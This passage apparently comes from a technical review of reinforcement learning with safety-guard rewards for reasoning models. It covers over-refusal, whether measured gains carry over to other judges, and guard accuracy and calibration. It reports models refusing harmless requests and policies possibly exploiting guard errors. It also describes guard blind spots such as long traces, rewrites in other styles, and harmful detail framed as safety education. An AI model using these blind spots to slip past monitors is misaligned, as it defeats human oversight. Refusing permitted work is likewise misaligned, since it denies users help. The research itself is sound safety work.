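About 90% of the test prompts were harmful, so many of the refusals behind the 96.6% rate may have been appropriate. The amount of over-refusal depends on which prompts the rate covers, which the Qwen team does not specify.

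The 96.6% refusal rate cannot be for the 210 benign prompts alone if each prompt got one response, because 202 refusals would give 96.2% and 203 would give 96.7%. No whole number of refusals out of 210 gives the table's rates of 5.3% and 6.5% either.

If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the over-refusal was severe. A model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one would have a rate of 90.5%. To reach 96.6%, the non-thinking model must have refused at least 134 of the 210 benign prompts, or 64%. The thinking model must have refused at least 103, or 49%. For each harmful prompt that a model did not refuse, it must have refused one more benign prompt.

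If the rate covers only the 2,000 harmful prompts, it does not measure over-refusal, and the small decline on ArenaHard would be the only sign of damage in the table. The published numbers alone do not establish that a guard-only reward makes a model refuse harmless requests, although this usual reading of the experiment is plausible.

### The same habit in other models

Kim and colleagues observed refusals of harmless prompts more directly. They briefly trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then applied GRPO with a safety reward from OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier that scores text for each type of harm. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous prompts as well. They give examples of these refusals but no rate, so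 the size of the effect is unknown.

In later runs, they kept the total at 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%, with a separate helpfulness reward on the harmless prompts. A larger harmful share made the model safer, but also made it refuse more often and shortened its reasoning.

Losing reasoning is a particular concern for models that write traces, since a stock refusal requires no thought about the request. Kim and colleagues report that their model's reasoning deteriorated in the harmful-only runs, but Qwen3-4B kept its mathematics score in thinking mode after guard-only training. This is possibly because Qwen3-4B was an established reasoning model, while Kim and colleagues' smaller model had only just learned the trace format, though neither study tests this.

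Wen and colleagues measured over-refusal on two kinds of harmless prompt. In one comparison run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on plain harmful prompts, with no attacker rewriting them, and used Qwen3Guard for the reward. The model's compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look like attacks fell from 99.2% to 49.6%, but its compliance on XSTest, a set of plainly worded harmless questions that can sound dangerous, rose from 94.0% to 99.6%. A team that tested only with XSTest would have concluded that the training reduced over-refusal.

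The reward in that run also encouraged refusal directly, by giving the model credit for refusing harmful prompts, so the run did not test the guard alone. It still shows that a model can refuse half of one kind of harmless request while answering almost all of another. It also makes the higher estimates for Qwen3-4B more believable, because they are for benign prompts from the same dataset.

Other teams now plan for the problem from the start by including harmless prompts, so that a model can't succeed by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, as do Kim and Kumar (2026) in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*.

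### A reward that penalizes refusals

The second reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the hybrid, adds a helpfulness score h from WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a separate reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the trace or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refusal can now score at most −5, which is usually better than an unsafe answer but worse than a reasonably helpful safe one. The limit applies to every prompt, so the policy loses reward even for refusing a request it should refuse. To score well on harmful prompts, it has to find safe replies that still give the user some help.

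Before training, Qwen3-4B answered the staircase prompt with a story about a character who rigs a step with a hidden mechanism and then covers up the crime. After training with the hybrid reward, it wrote about the character's motives, false clues and the consequences of the act, and advised against including harmful instructions. A guard-only reward would score this second answer no higher than a one-line refusal.

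The hybrid reward reduced refusals to 5.3% in non-thinking mode and 6.2% in thinking mode, below their levels before training. ArenaHard scores rose in both modes. But in thinking mode, the knowledge score fell from 55.9 to 51.2, the largest drop in the table, and the mathematics score fell by 2.1 points. Safety as judged by Qwen3-235B was also 13 to 16 points lower than with the guard-only reward. Part of that difference could come from the Controversial label, because the hybrid formula penalizes "unsafe" text and the Qwen team does not specify whether that still includes Controversial text.

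The two judges also differ on how safe the hybrid model is. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard classifies 98.1% of the trained model's responses as safe and Qwen3-235B classifies 86.5% as safe, a gap of 11.6 points. Before training, the gap was 17.2 points. In thinking mode, it fell from 15.2 points to 14.0. Because WildGuard was more lenient from the start, the gap alone is not evidence that the policy learned to produce harm that guards overlook.

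Training against Qwen3Guard seems to have removed mostly the kinds of harm that WildGuard also detects. Before training, Qwen3-235B flagged 52.5% of the non-thinking responses as unsafe, and WildGuard must have passed at least a third of those. After hybrid training, Qwen3-235B flagged only 13.5%, but WildGuard must have passed at least 86% of them. In thinking mode, the minimum share that WildGuard passed rose from 27% to 84%. The responses still flagged could be harmful ones that both guards miss, or borderline ones that Qwen3-235B judges too strictly. Telling these apart would take human labels.

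## Do gains measured by the guard carry over to other tests?

When the reward rises during training, the policy is improving according to one judge, on one set of prompts and under one set of instructions. Users bring other prompts and instructions, and another judge may use a different threshold for what is safe. In several training studies, the gains shrank or disappeared when the prompts or instructions changed. They mostly remained when measured with a different judge, but few researchers have tried that.

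### A rising reward and a flat test result

The clearest failure comes from a run that used a general-purpose language model as the judge, not a guard. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, applied GRPO to VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 graded each answer and each reasoning trace from 1 (no harmful help) to 5 (complete harmful help). For a harmful request, the reward was

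$$r = 0.75\,\frac{5 - g_{\text{answer}}}{4} + 0.25\,\frac{5 - g_{\text{trace}}}{4}$$

A refusal earns a reward of 1 after a clean trace and 0.75 after a trace full of usable harmful detail. For harmless requests, the reward depends on how helpful the answer is. A response with no final answer earns nothing.

The paper also uses "guardrail", but for a system prompt, which here is a standing instruction, placed before the conversation, to refuse harmful requests and help with the rest. The model had this prompt during training and validation but not in the final test, because people who download an open model may not use it.

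Every 50 steps, Latif and colleagues measured the average reward on 40 validation prompts. It rose from 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150, then fell to 0.82 at step 300. They gave the step-150 model 200 other harmful requests and collected eight responses to each. Opus judged 15.2% of the responses unsafe, compared with 15.4% before training. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.6.

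Opus graded both the training and the test by nearly the same criteria, so a change of judge can't explain this result. The prompts, the system prompt and the sampling settings all changed at once, and the experiment does not separate their effects. There may also have been little gain to carry over. Training rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the validation rewards varied as much, an average over 40 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the whole rise. (Reusing the same 40 prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that.)

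The same reward and system prompt did produce a gain with evolution strategies, an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights by trial and error. At each step, Latif and colleagues made 30 copies of the model and added small random changes to the weights of each. Every copy answered ten training prompts, and its average reward became its score. The algorithm then moved the model towards the changes in high-scoring copies and away from those in low-scoring ones. One version added an anchor that pulls the weights back to their starting values:

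$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\hat{g}_t - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

Here θ is the weights, $\hat{g}_t$ is the update direction computed from the scores, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the anchor. With the settings used, the anchor removed 0.5% of the distance between the current and starting weights at each step.

| Training of VibeThinker-3B | Training prompts | Unsafe responses in the test | Mathematics accuracy |
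|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with anchor | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |

Only the anchored version clearly improved on the starting model. GRPO had the highest average training reward of the three methods (about 0.86, compared with less than 0.80 for the others) but the smallest gain in the test. The rewards are only loosely comparable because GRPO trained on different prompts.

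Latif and colleagues attribute GRPO's weakness to groups in which every response gets the same reward, which provides no training signal. With the safety system prompt in place, all eight responses to a harmful request may be clean refusals. Each prompt in a set of 30 comes up about 80 times in a run, so most could soon stop contributing. Evolution strategies compare whole models on batches of ten prompts, where exact ties are unlikely.

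This is plausible for small prompt sets, but nobody measured the share of zero-signal groups. It also doesn't explain why GRPO still showed no detectable gain after the set was enlarged to 1,000 prompts to solve the problem. In exploratory runs with 30 to 800 prompts, the unsafe rate ended between 16.6% and 23.7%, above the starting model's 15.4%. Evolution strategies also collected more feedback, with about 3,000 grades per training prompt compared with about 19 for GRPO. The comparison is therefore better evidence about these particular configurations than about the two algorithms. It does suggest that removing the system prompt was not the whole problem, since the anchored model also trained with the system prompt and kept its gain.

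Small tests of this kind can easily mislead. Latif and colleagues ran the test twice on the same GRPO model, with the same recorded settings and a single response per prompt. The model looked 3.0 points less safe than the starting model in the first run and 5.5 points safer in the second.

### Self-play with WildGuard's verdicts

Liu and colleagues used a true guard as the reward in *Chasing Moving Targets*, their study of self-play. One model takes both roles in a game. As attacker it rewrites a prompt, and as defender it answers the result. The defender's reward has three parts:

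$$R = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{refusal}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The first part of the reward is positive for a harmless response and negative for a harmful one. The second is positive when the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative when it does the opposite. The third is positive if the response separates its reasoning from its answer in the required format. WildGuard provides the labels for the first two parts, but its input never includes the defender's reasoning.

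The refusal term depends on whether WildGuard classifies the prompt as harmful, so a misclassified prompt reverses its sign. The term also makes a flat refusal the highest-scoring reply to a harmful prompt. If the first two parts are worth one point each, a refusal earns 2, a safe reply that offers some limited help earns 0, and a harmful answer earns −2. The Qwen team's hybrid reward instead penalizes refusals, even of harmful requests.

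The attacker's reward is the opposite of the first two parts of the defender's reward, so the attacker can win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. This discourages the defender from refusing everything. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 starting prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. Their training algorithm compares each response with the others for the same role in the batch, not with other responses to the same prompt. A prompt that always gets the same verdict can still provide a training signal, which avoids the zero-signal groups that occur in GRPO.

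They trained three Qwen2.5 models and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had its safety training removed. In the main runs, the models also learned to imitate their own earlier answers to ordinary requests. WildGuard graded the standard safety tests, and other judges graded the tests that used three automated attack programs, which adapt to the model under test. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

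| Test | Judge | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | WildGuard | 86.6 → 53.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 74.2 → 37.2 |
| HarmBench, adversarial prompts | WildGuard | 26.5 → 17.8 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 13.1 → 6.4 |
| PAIR | HarmBench's classifier | 29.7 → 14.8 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 21.8 → 10.8 |
| AutoDAN | HarmBench's classifier | 51.8 → 45.2 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 17.0 → 10.5 |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4o | 88 → 62 | 88 → 80 | 76 → 66 |

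All the rates fell, by 33% to 52% of their starting values under WildGuard, 13% to 51% under HarmBench's classifier, and 9% to 30% under GPT-4o. The smaller gains under GPT-4o do not necessarily mean that the gains under WildGuard were overstated, because GPT-4o graded X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation and is harder to resist. X-Teaming also covered only 50 harmful behaviours, so the fall from 88% to 80% amounts to four of them. The comparison leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate on WildJailbreak fell from 67.5% to 21.4% under WildGuard, a larger gain than any of the Qwen models had.

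Liu and colleagues offer two more arguments that the gains are not specific to WildGuard. In the more informative one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B again with Qwen3Guard as the reward and used WildGuard to grade both versions. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1% for the model trained on Qwen3Guard and 48.9% for the one trained on WildGuard. If the model trained on WildGuard had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard's errors, it should have scored better than the other model, but it did slightly worse on eight of eleven measures and tied on one. Some exploitation is still possible. Qwen3Guard may give better feedback, which could hide a small advantage from exploiting WildGuard's errors, and the comparison cannot detect exploitation of errors that the two guards share.

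The other argument, that four of the benchmarks score models against predefined labels without any guard, is weaker. Those labels only record whether a prompt is harmful, so something still has to judge the response. According to the study's appendix, the evaluation cuts each answer to 512 tokens and sends it to a harmfulness or refusal classifier. The claim that every model improved on these four benchmarks is also false, since Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

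### New prompts with the same guard

Self-play also gave better results than training on a fixed set of prompts. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B only as a defender, its responses to the training prompts soon became almost perfectly harmless. But on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, this training lowered the attack success rate only from 74.2% to 51.4%, while self-play lowered it to 27.2%. Neither run included the imitation of earlier answers. WildGuard supplied the reward in both runs and graded this test, so the defender-only model's gap between training and test came from the prompts.

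The same experiments included AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary instruction-following in which another language model compares the answers with GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% before training to 22.5% after defender-only training and 21.0% after self-play, but was 38.1% when the self-play run included the imitation data. WildGuard's labels could not be used to detect this loss, because a dull answer and a good one are both harmless and both count as answers rather than refusals.

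The loss seems to come more from learning to reason in the new format than from the guard's safety reward. A self-play run without the reasoning format or any imitation data kept a win rate of 37.7%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the reasoning caused a different problem, over-refusal. The model complied with only 52.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look like attacks, down from 98.4% before training, whereas the full method kept compliance at 93.6%. Explicitly rewarding a model for answering harmless prompts does not always prevent over-refusal.

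### When one guard trains and grades

Evaluation is circular when the same judge supplies the reward and grades the result. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. Its main subject is whether training on trick questions makes models better at noticing hidden harm, which was tested partly by adding that training to an existing safety method called SInternal.

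SInternal has two stages. The model first learns to judge whether its own answers are safe by imitating critiques from a larger model. It then trains with GRPO, and in this study the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard supplied the safety reward. An answer scored 1 if the guard labelled it Safe and 0 otherwise, including when the label was Controversial. If the prompt was harmless, an answer that the guard labelled a refusal also scored 0. Very long responses lost up to one point, and a response without the tags around its reasoning got −1.

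The guard scored only the final answer, so harmful content in the trace did not lower the policy's reward. The training set of 9,100 items contained 3,791 harmful prompts, 2,309 harmless ones and 3,000 mathematics problems, which a simple rule scored. Wang and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus.

The same Qwen3Guard model then graded all the safety tests and the test for over-refusal. Each cell in the table below gives the result before and after the complete two-stage method. The first four rows are percentages, and the safety rows count both Unsafe and Controversial answers.

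| Test | Judge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Qwen3Guard | 83.00 → 39.73 | 82.00 → 2.25 | 77.00 → 1.45 |
| Strata-Sword | Qwen3Guard | 59.39 → 28.57 | 38.42 → 5.15 | 34.33 → 7.03 |
| SafeDialBench | Qwen3Guard | 56.00 → 34.29 | 63.00 → 17.43 | 65.00 → 20.74 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | Qwen3Guard | 4.80 → 4.45 | 4.00 → 4.40 | 4.00 → 3.60 |
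| Trick questions (score from 0 to 5) | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.12 → 1.31 | 3.63 → 3.18 | 3.95 → 3.77 |

A hypothetical case shows how such a test can exaggerate gains. Suppose that 40% of a model's responses are harmful and the guard misses a quarter of them, so it flags 30% of all responses. Training reduces the harmful responses that the guard catches. Afterwards, 12% of responses are still harmful, but the guard catches only a sixth of them, so it flags 2%. The true rate of harmful responses has fallen by 70%, while the measured rate has fallen by 93%. The model is safer, but nobody could work out how much safer from the guard's figures.

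We don't know whether something like this happened to the two Qwen3 models. Their unsafe rates fell to about 2% on WildJailbreak, and that drop could be almost entirely real, because the same dataset supplied 2,000 of the harmful training prompts. A circular test can still measure how well gains carry over to new prompts. Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate fell by 98% on WildJailbreak but by 68% on SafeDialBench, which has longer dialogues and counts a dialogue as unsafe if the guard flags any turn.

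Using the same guard for training and testing causes more trouble when a study ranks different methods. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on example answers, without a guard reward. Qwen3Guard flagged 65% of that model's WildJailbreak responses, compared with 1.45% after SInternal. Much of this gap may reflect better training, but only the SInternal model had been trained with Qwen3Guard as a reward. The study's main comparison avoids this imbalance because both sides were trained with that reward. The average unsafe rate was 15.05% when SInternal started from models already trained on trick questions, compared with 17.40% when it started from the original models.

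All three models scored lower after training on the trick questions, which Qwen3Guard did not grade. These questions test whether a model notices a false premise or a play on words, so the decline is not evidence of hidden harm, but it does show that the models got worse at something the guard's verdicts could not measure. The first stage may have caused some or all of the decline. Because the table combines the two stages, it also doesn't show how much the guard reward affected safety.

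Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained on ShieldGemma or Llama Guard. The archive of Latif and colleagues contains an early evolution strategies run with a Llama Guard reward, but they report no results for it.

### Keeping the grader out of the reward

Researchers can avoid circular evaluation by using a reference judge, a second judge that scores outputs for measurement but is not part of the reward. The Qwen team used two reference judges in its Qwen3-4B experiment. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as a reference judge when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with WildGuard's verdicts as the reward.

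Chen and colleagues also used separate models for reward and grading, with ArmoRM supplying Beacon's reward and Llama Guard 3 grading the results. After training with Beacon, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses fell from 35.1% to 4.0% on HarmBench and from 38.4% to 2.0% on WildJailbreak. These reductions are comparable to those of SInternal, and the policy could not have learned Llama Guard 3's particular errors from its verdicts. Large gains can therefore carry over from one scorer to another. The reward accounts for only part of these gains, though, because Beacon also relies on safe reference answers.

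The same evaluation gives a much less even picture of plain GRPO with binary rewards. All figures are in percent, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 38.2 → 32.6 | 35.1 → 27.7 | 57.0 → 31.9 | 52.3 → 18.8 |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 43.0 → 34.5 | 38.4 → 30.1 | 53.2 → 36.5 | 49.7 → 12.4 |
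| Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | 8.3 → 32.0 | 4.5 → 2.2 | 63.6 → 24.0 | 54.0 → 7.7 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 2.0 | 1.2 → 6.4 | 0.4 → 25.6 |

Harmful responses became rarer in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-4B on StrongREJECT, where the harmful share of its responses almost quadrupled, although it fell on the other two tests. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reduced harmful responses the most but began to refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts. A team using only one of these tests could have reached a quite different conclusion about the same training. The judge behind the binary rewards is unnamed, so these results can't show how well gains from a particular guard carry over to other tests.

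The measured unsafe rate also depends on which model serves as the reference judge. Latif and colleagues had three general-purpose models grade the same set of responses. Claude Haiku rated about 23% of them unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. They report that the judges still ranked different models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. If so, changing the judge could change two models' unsafe rates without changing which model is rated safer.

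But the three models they list as an illustration, all variants of the open model family OLMo 3, do not fit that description. Haiku rated the one trained on general tasks the least safe, with 67% unsafe responses, while the GPT model rated it the safest of the three, at 31%. Two raters' scores can correlate highly over a wide range of models even if the raters rank similar models in a different order, and a policy before and after safety training may be that similar.

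A classifier that played no part in training provides some evidence that the gains carry over for the anchored version of VibeThinker-3B. It belongs to SORRY-Bench, one of the two sources of test prompts, and measures how often a model fulfils harmful requests. The rate was 38.5% for the original model and 19.0% for the anchored one. This is a larger relative reduction than Opus found, although Latif and colleagues caution that the two measurements may have used different settings.

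## How reliable are guard verdicts on the outputs of reasoning models?

Different judges can give very different unsafe rates for the same responses, so a team choosing a guard needs to know how often its verdicts match human labels. For a reasoning model, the team needs to know this for both the reasoning trace and the final answer. Most guards were trained on ordinary chatbot replies, and some of the best known are clearly less accurate on traces.

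### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

A guard's accuracy is how often its "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts are correct. It ranks responses well if it gives harmful ones higher harm probabilities than harmless ones. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose a guard reads ten responses, four of which are harmful. It flags three of the harmful responses and one harmless one. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, is 3/4. Its recall, the share of harmful responses that it flags, is also 3/4. The F1 score combines the two:

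$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.75$$

A guard's F1 score depends on the share of test responses that are harmful. A guard that flagged everything would score 0.57 on these ten responses and 0.67 on a test where half the responses are harmful.

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the guard's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the verdict it chose. Researchers sort the verdicts into M bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there, and average the gaps:

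$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin m, and N is the total number of verdicts. Suppose the guard gave eight of its ten verdicts with 95% confidence and got six of them right, a gap of 0.20. It gave the other two with 60% confidence and got both right, a gap of 0.40. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the ECE, which here is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24.

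A low ECE does not make a judge useful. Lee and colleagues checked their judges on 1,609 human-labelled responses from WildGuardTest, of which 267 (16.6%) were harmful. A judge that gave every response a harm probability of 0.166 would have an ECE of about zero, but it would catch none of the harmful responses and could not rank responses by harmfulness. A judge can also rank responses well and still have a mediocre F1. Jev scored the harmful response higher in about 95% of harmful-harmless pairs from this set, but its F1 was 0.768.

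### Guard accuracy on reasoning traces

The Qwen team built the "Think" test in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by giving prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, to existing reasoning models and labelling the resulting traces and responses by hand. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,200 traces from eight reasoning models, each labelled by three safety researchers. They also trained small guards, called ReasoningShield, specifically for traces.

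The table gives F1 in percent. The first two columns of results come from the Qwen team, and the other three from Li and colleagues.

| Guard | Ordinary BeaverTails responses | "Think" test | Ordinary answers | Traces, open models | Traces, commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.6 | 59.3 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 71.4 | 80.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
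| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.4 | 61.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 67.6 | 68.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.6 | 84.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ReasoningShield 3B | not tested | not tested | 85.0 | 91.8 | 81.4 |

The two teams found much the same pattern using different data and labels. WildGuard scores about 13 points lower on reasoning outputs from the Qwen team's test and on open-model traces than on ordinary answers. Llama Guard 4 scores 9 to 13 points lower, while Llama Guard 3 scores slightly higher. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with the newer, larger Llama Guard 4 could therefore make the reward less reliable on traces. These differences are approximate because the share of harmful items may vary between tests.

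Each test favours its makers' own guard. Qwen3Guard was trained on output from reasoning models, and ReasoningShield was trained on 7,000 traces from the same four open models that appear in its test, labelled under the same definitions of harm. ReasoningShield scored ten points lower on commercial models absent from its training data. Neither test includes the other team's guard, so the scores of 84.0 and 91.8 do not show which is better.

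The instructions a judge receives can matter almost as much as its training. GPT-4o scored 76.0 on the open-model traces with Llama Guard 3's prompt and 87.8 with the longer ReasoningShield prompt, which asks for a step-by-step analysis of the trace. The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, averaged 80.6 across the trace test, though it was designed for prompts and ordinary responses.

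This extra analysis slows scoring. ReasoningShield 3B writes about 260 tokens per verdict. In Li and colleagues' speed test, it processed 0.17 samples per second, compared with 5.41 for Llama Guard 3. At those rates, scoring the 76,800 rollouts of one of Lee and colleagues' runs would take about 125 hours with ReasoningShield 3B and about four with Llama Guard 3. Software that processes many requests at once would shorten both times.

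In a pilot, Li and colleagues tested six moderation tools on 800 answers and 800 reasoning traces from commercial models, about half of them unsafe. All six tools scored lower on traces than on answers for each of the three models with published results. The largest drop was 35.2 points, for the first Llama Guard on output from Grok-3. WildGuard's score fell from 53.9 on answers to 21.4 on traces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Llama Guard 3's fell only from 29.7 to 29.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

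The pilot's scores on answers are also very low. On a test where half the items are unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 67, and only one of the pilot's 36 scores is higher (WildGuard's 67.3 on Grok-3's answers). The guards evidently missed much of what the human labellers considered unsafe, even without a trace to read. Differing definitions may explain some of this. In the main test, Li and colleagues counted text as unsafe if it hinted at a harmful method without giving enough detail to carry it out, and a guard with a narrower definition would pass such text by design.

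Borderline passages seem to be especially common in reasoning traces. When the Qwen team added the Controversial label to its 4-billion-parameter guard and counted it as unsafe, the score on the "Think" test rose from 77.1 to 82.5. On the six tests of ordinary English responses, the same change raised the score by at most 2.1 points and sometimes lowered it.

### Why traces are hard to judge

Unsafe answers in the ordinary benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined are mostly shorter than 500 tokens, while unsafe reasoning traces can exceed 3,000. A guard gives one verdict for the whole text, so it can miss a few dangerous sentences in a long, mostly harmless trace. Li and colleagues tested this by cutting 200 traces into windows of 100 tokens and counting a trace as unsafe if the guard flagged any window. This raised Llama Guard 4's F1 from 50.7 to 76.7 and WildGuard's from 63.9 to 85.3.

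This method would be risky as a reward because each extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag 26% of harmless traces that are 3,000 tokens long. Li and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the windows, and a guard can have a high F1 score despite many false alarms. If 60% of the 200 traces were unsafe, a guard that flagged every trace would have an F1 score of 75, almost as high as Llama Guard 4's score with windows.

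Length is only part of the difficulty. The Claude traces in the pilot had a median length of 182 tokens, and even among those of 128 tokens or fewer, the tools found only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Li and colleagues found that Claude often presented a harmful request as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping the details that someone could misuse. They also rewrote 100 risky traces in five ways, including with synonyms, in mixed languages, and in an academic or poetic style. Llama Guard 4 caught a third of the 500 rewritten traces.

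Reasoning traces are informal and often change direction. They use words such as "wait", "maybe" and "however" much more often than ordinary answers do. A trace may work out part of a harmful method, reject it, and end with a safe plan. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks QwQ-32B how public data could reveal a chief executive's home address and family details. The trace lists property records, social media and data brokers as sources, then plans to present the material as privacy advice. A guard that gives most weight to the conclusion would pass this trace, even though anyone who can read it would still see the sources.

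The same sentence can also have opposite functions in different traces. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces with one of 16 roles. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is a genuine acknowledgment of risk if the model then refuses, but only a disclaimer if it goes on to help. A guard that reads short windows may not have the later text needed to tell which it is.

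Kakkar and colleagues tested general-purpose language models and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes reached an F1 of about 0.70 to 0.85 when separating harmful sentences from the rest, but only 0.25 to 0.50 when identifying all 16 roles. The best general-purpose model reached 0.56 on the 16 roles. These results show that the task is hard, but they don't give any guard's error rate, because the experiments did not include Llama Guard, WildGuard or any other guard classifier. The labels are also uncertain, because people labelled just 691 sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset using some of those as examples.

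*HarmThoughts* contains no traces labelled safe overall, so it cannot show how often a model considers harmful details and then successfully rejects them. In the traces it does contain, harmful content often appears without much warning. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before the first harmful step contained neither a safety concern nor an attempt to justify helping.

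### Calibration on ordinary responses

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. When the guards classified responses, their average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. Llama Guard 3 averaged 24.0% and WildGuard 18.8%. The study treats anything above 10% as poor. The guards tended to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

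Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, made calibration worse in some cases. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.3% on plain harmful prompts from HarmBench and 34.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts from the same project. Most of the error on the jailbreak set must have come from underconfidence, meaning that verdicts were right more often than their confidence implied. WildGuard's F1 on that set was 92.8%, so at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which leaves at least 21 points due to underconfidence.

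In the same jailbreak test, the guards were generally better calibrated on responses than on prompts. But some rewards depend on prompt verdicts. In the self-play experiments described earlier, a refusal earned or lost points depending on how WildGuard labeled the prompt.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Liu and colleagues grouped the jailbreak responses by the ten chat models that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala, an older open model. Llama Guard 3's ECE ranged from 17.1% to 36.5%, and its F1 from 60.0 to 91.2. Some of this variation may be noise, since each group contained only part of the test set. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on responses from a single model generalise poorly. If so, calibration could also change during reinforcement learning, because training changes how the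 policy writes.

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard look better calibrated in more recent measurements. Lee and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9% for Llama Guard 3, 5.6% for WildGuard and 1.4% for Jev on the human-labelled WildGuardTest responses. Liu and colleagues had earlier found 11.1% for Llama Guard 3 and 15.9% for WildGuard on nearly the same responses. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the teams may have used different prompt templates, divided confidence into different bins, or extracted the guards' probabilities differently. A single ECE figure is therefore weak grounds for choosing a guard, unless the team that measured it used the same setup as the planned training run.

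None of these studies measures calibration on reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues used ordinary chat responses, as did Lee and colleagues, while the benchmarks for traces report accuracy and, in one case, ranking. Calibration may be worse on traces, because ECE is at least the gap between a guard's average confidence and its overall accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on traces lengthened to about 10,000 tokens, it was right 49.5% of the time. Nobody reported its confidence on these traces, but if it still averaged 90%, its ECE was at least 40%.

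### Which calibration errors reach the policy?

A filter or a human reviewer may use a guard's probability directly, for example to decide which responses need a second look. When the probability serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, further calculations remove some of its calibration errors.

Temperature scaling is a standard correction for overconfidence. It divides the guard's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. For a harm probability p, the result is

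$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}$$

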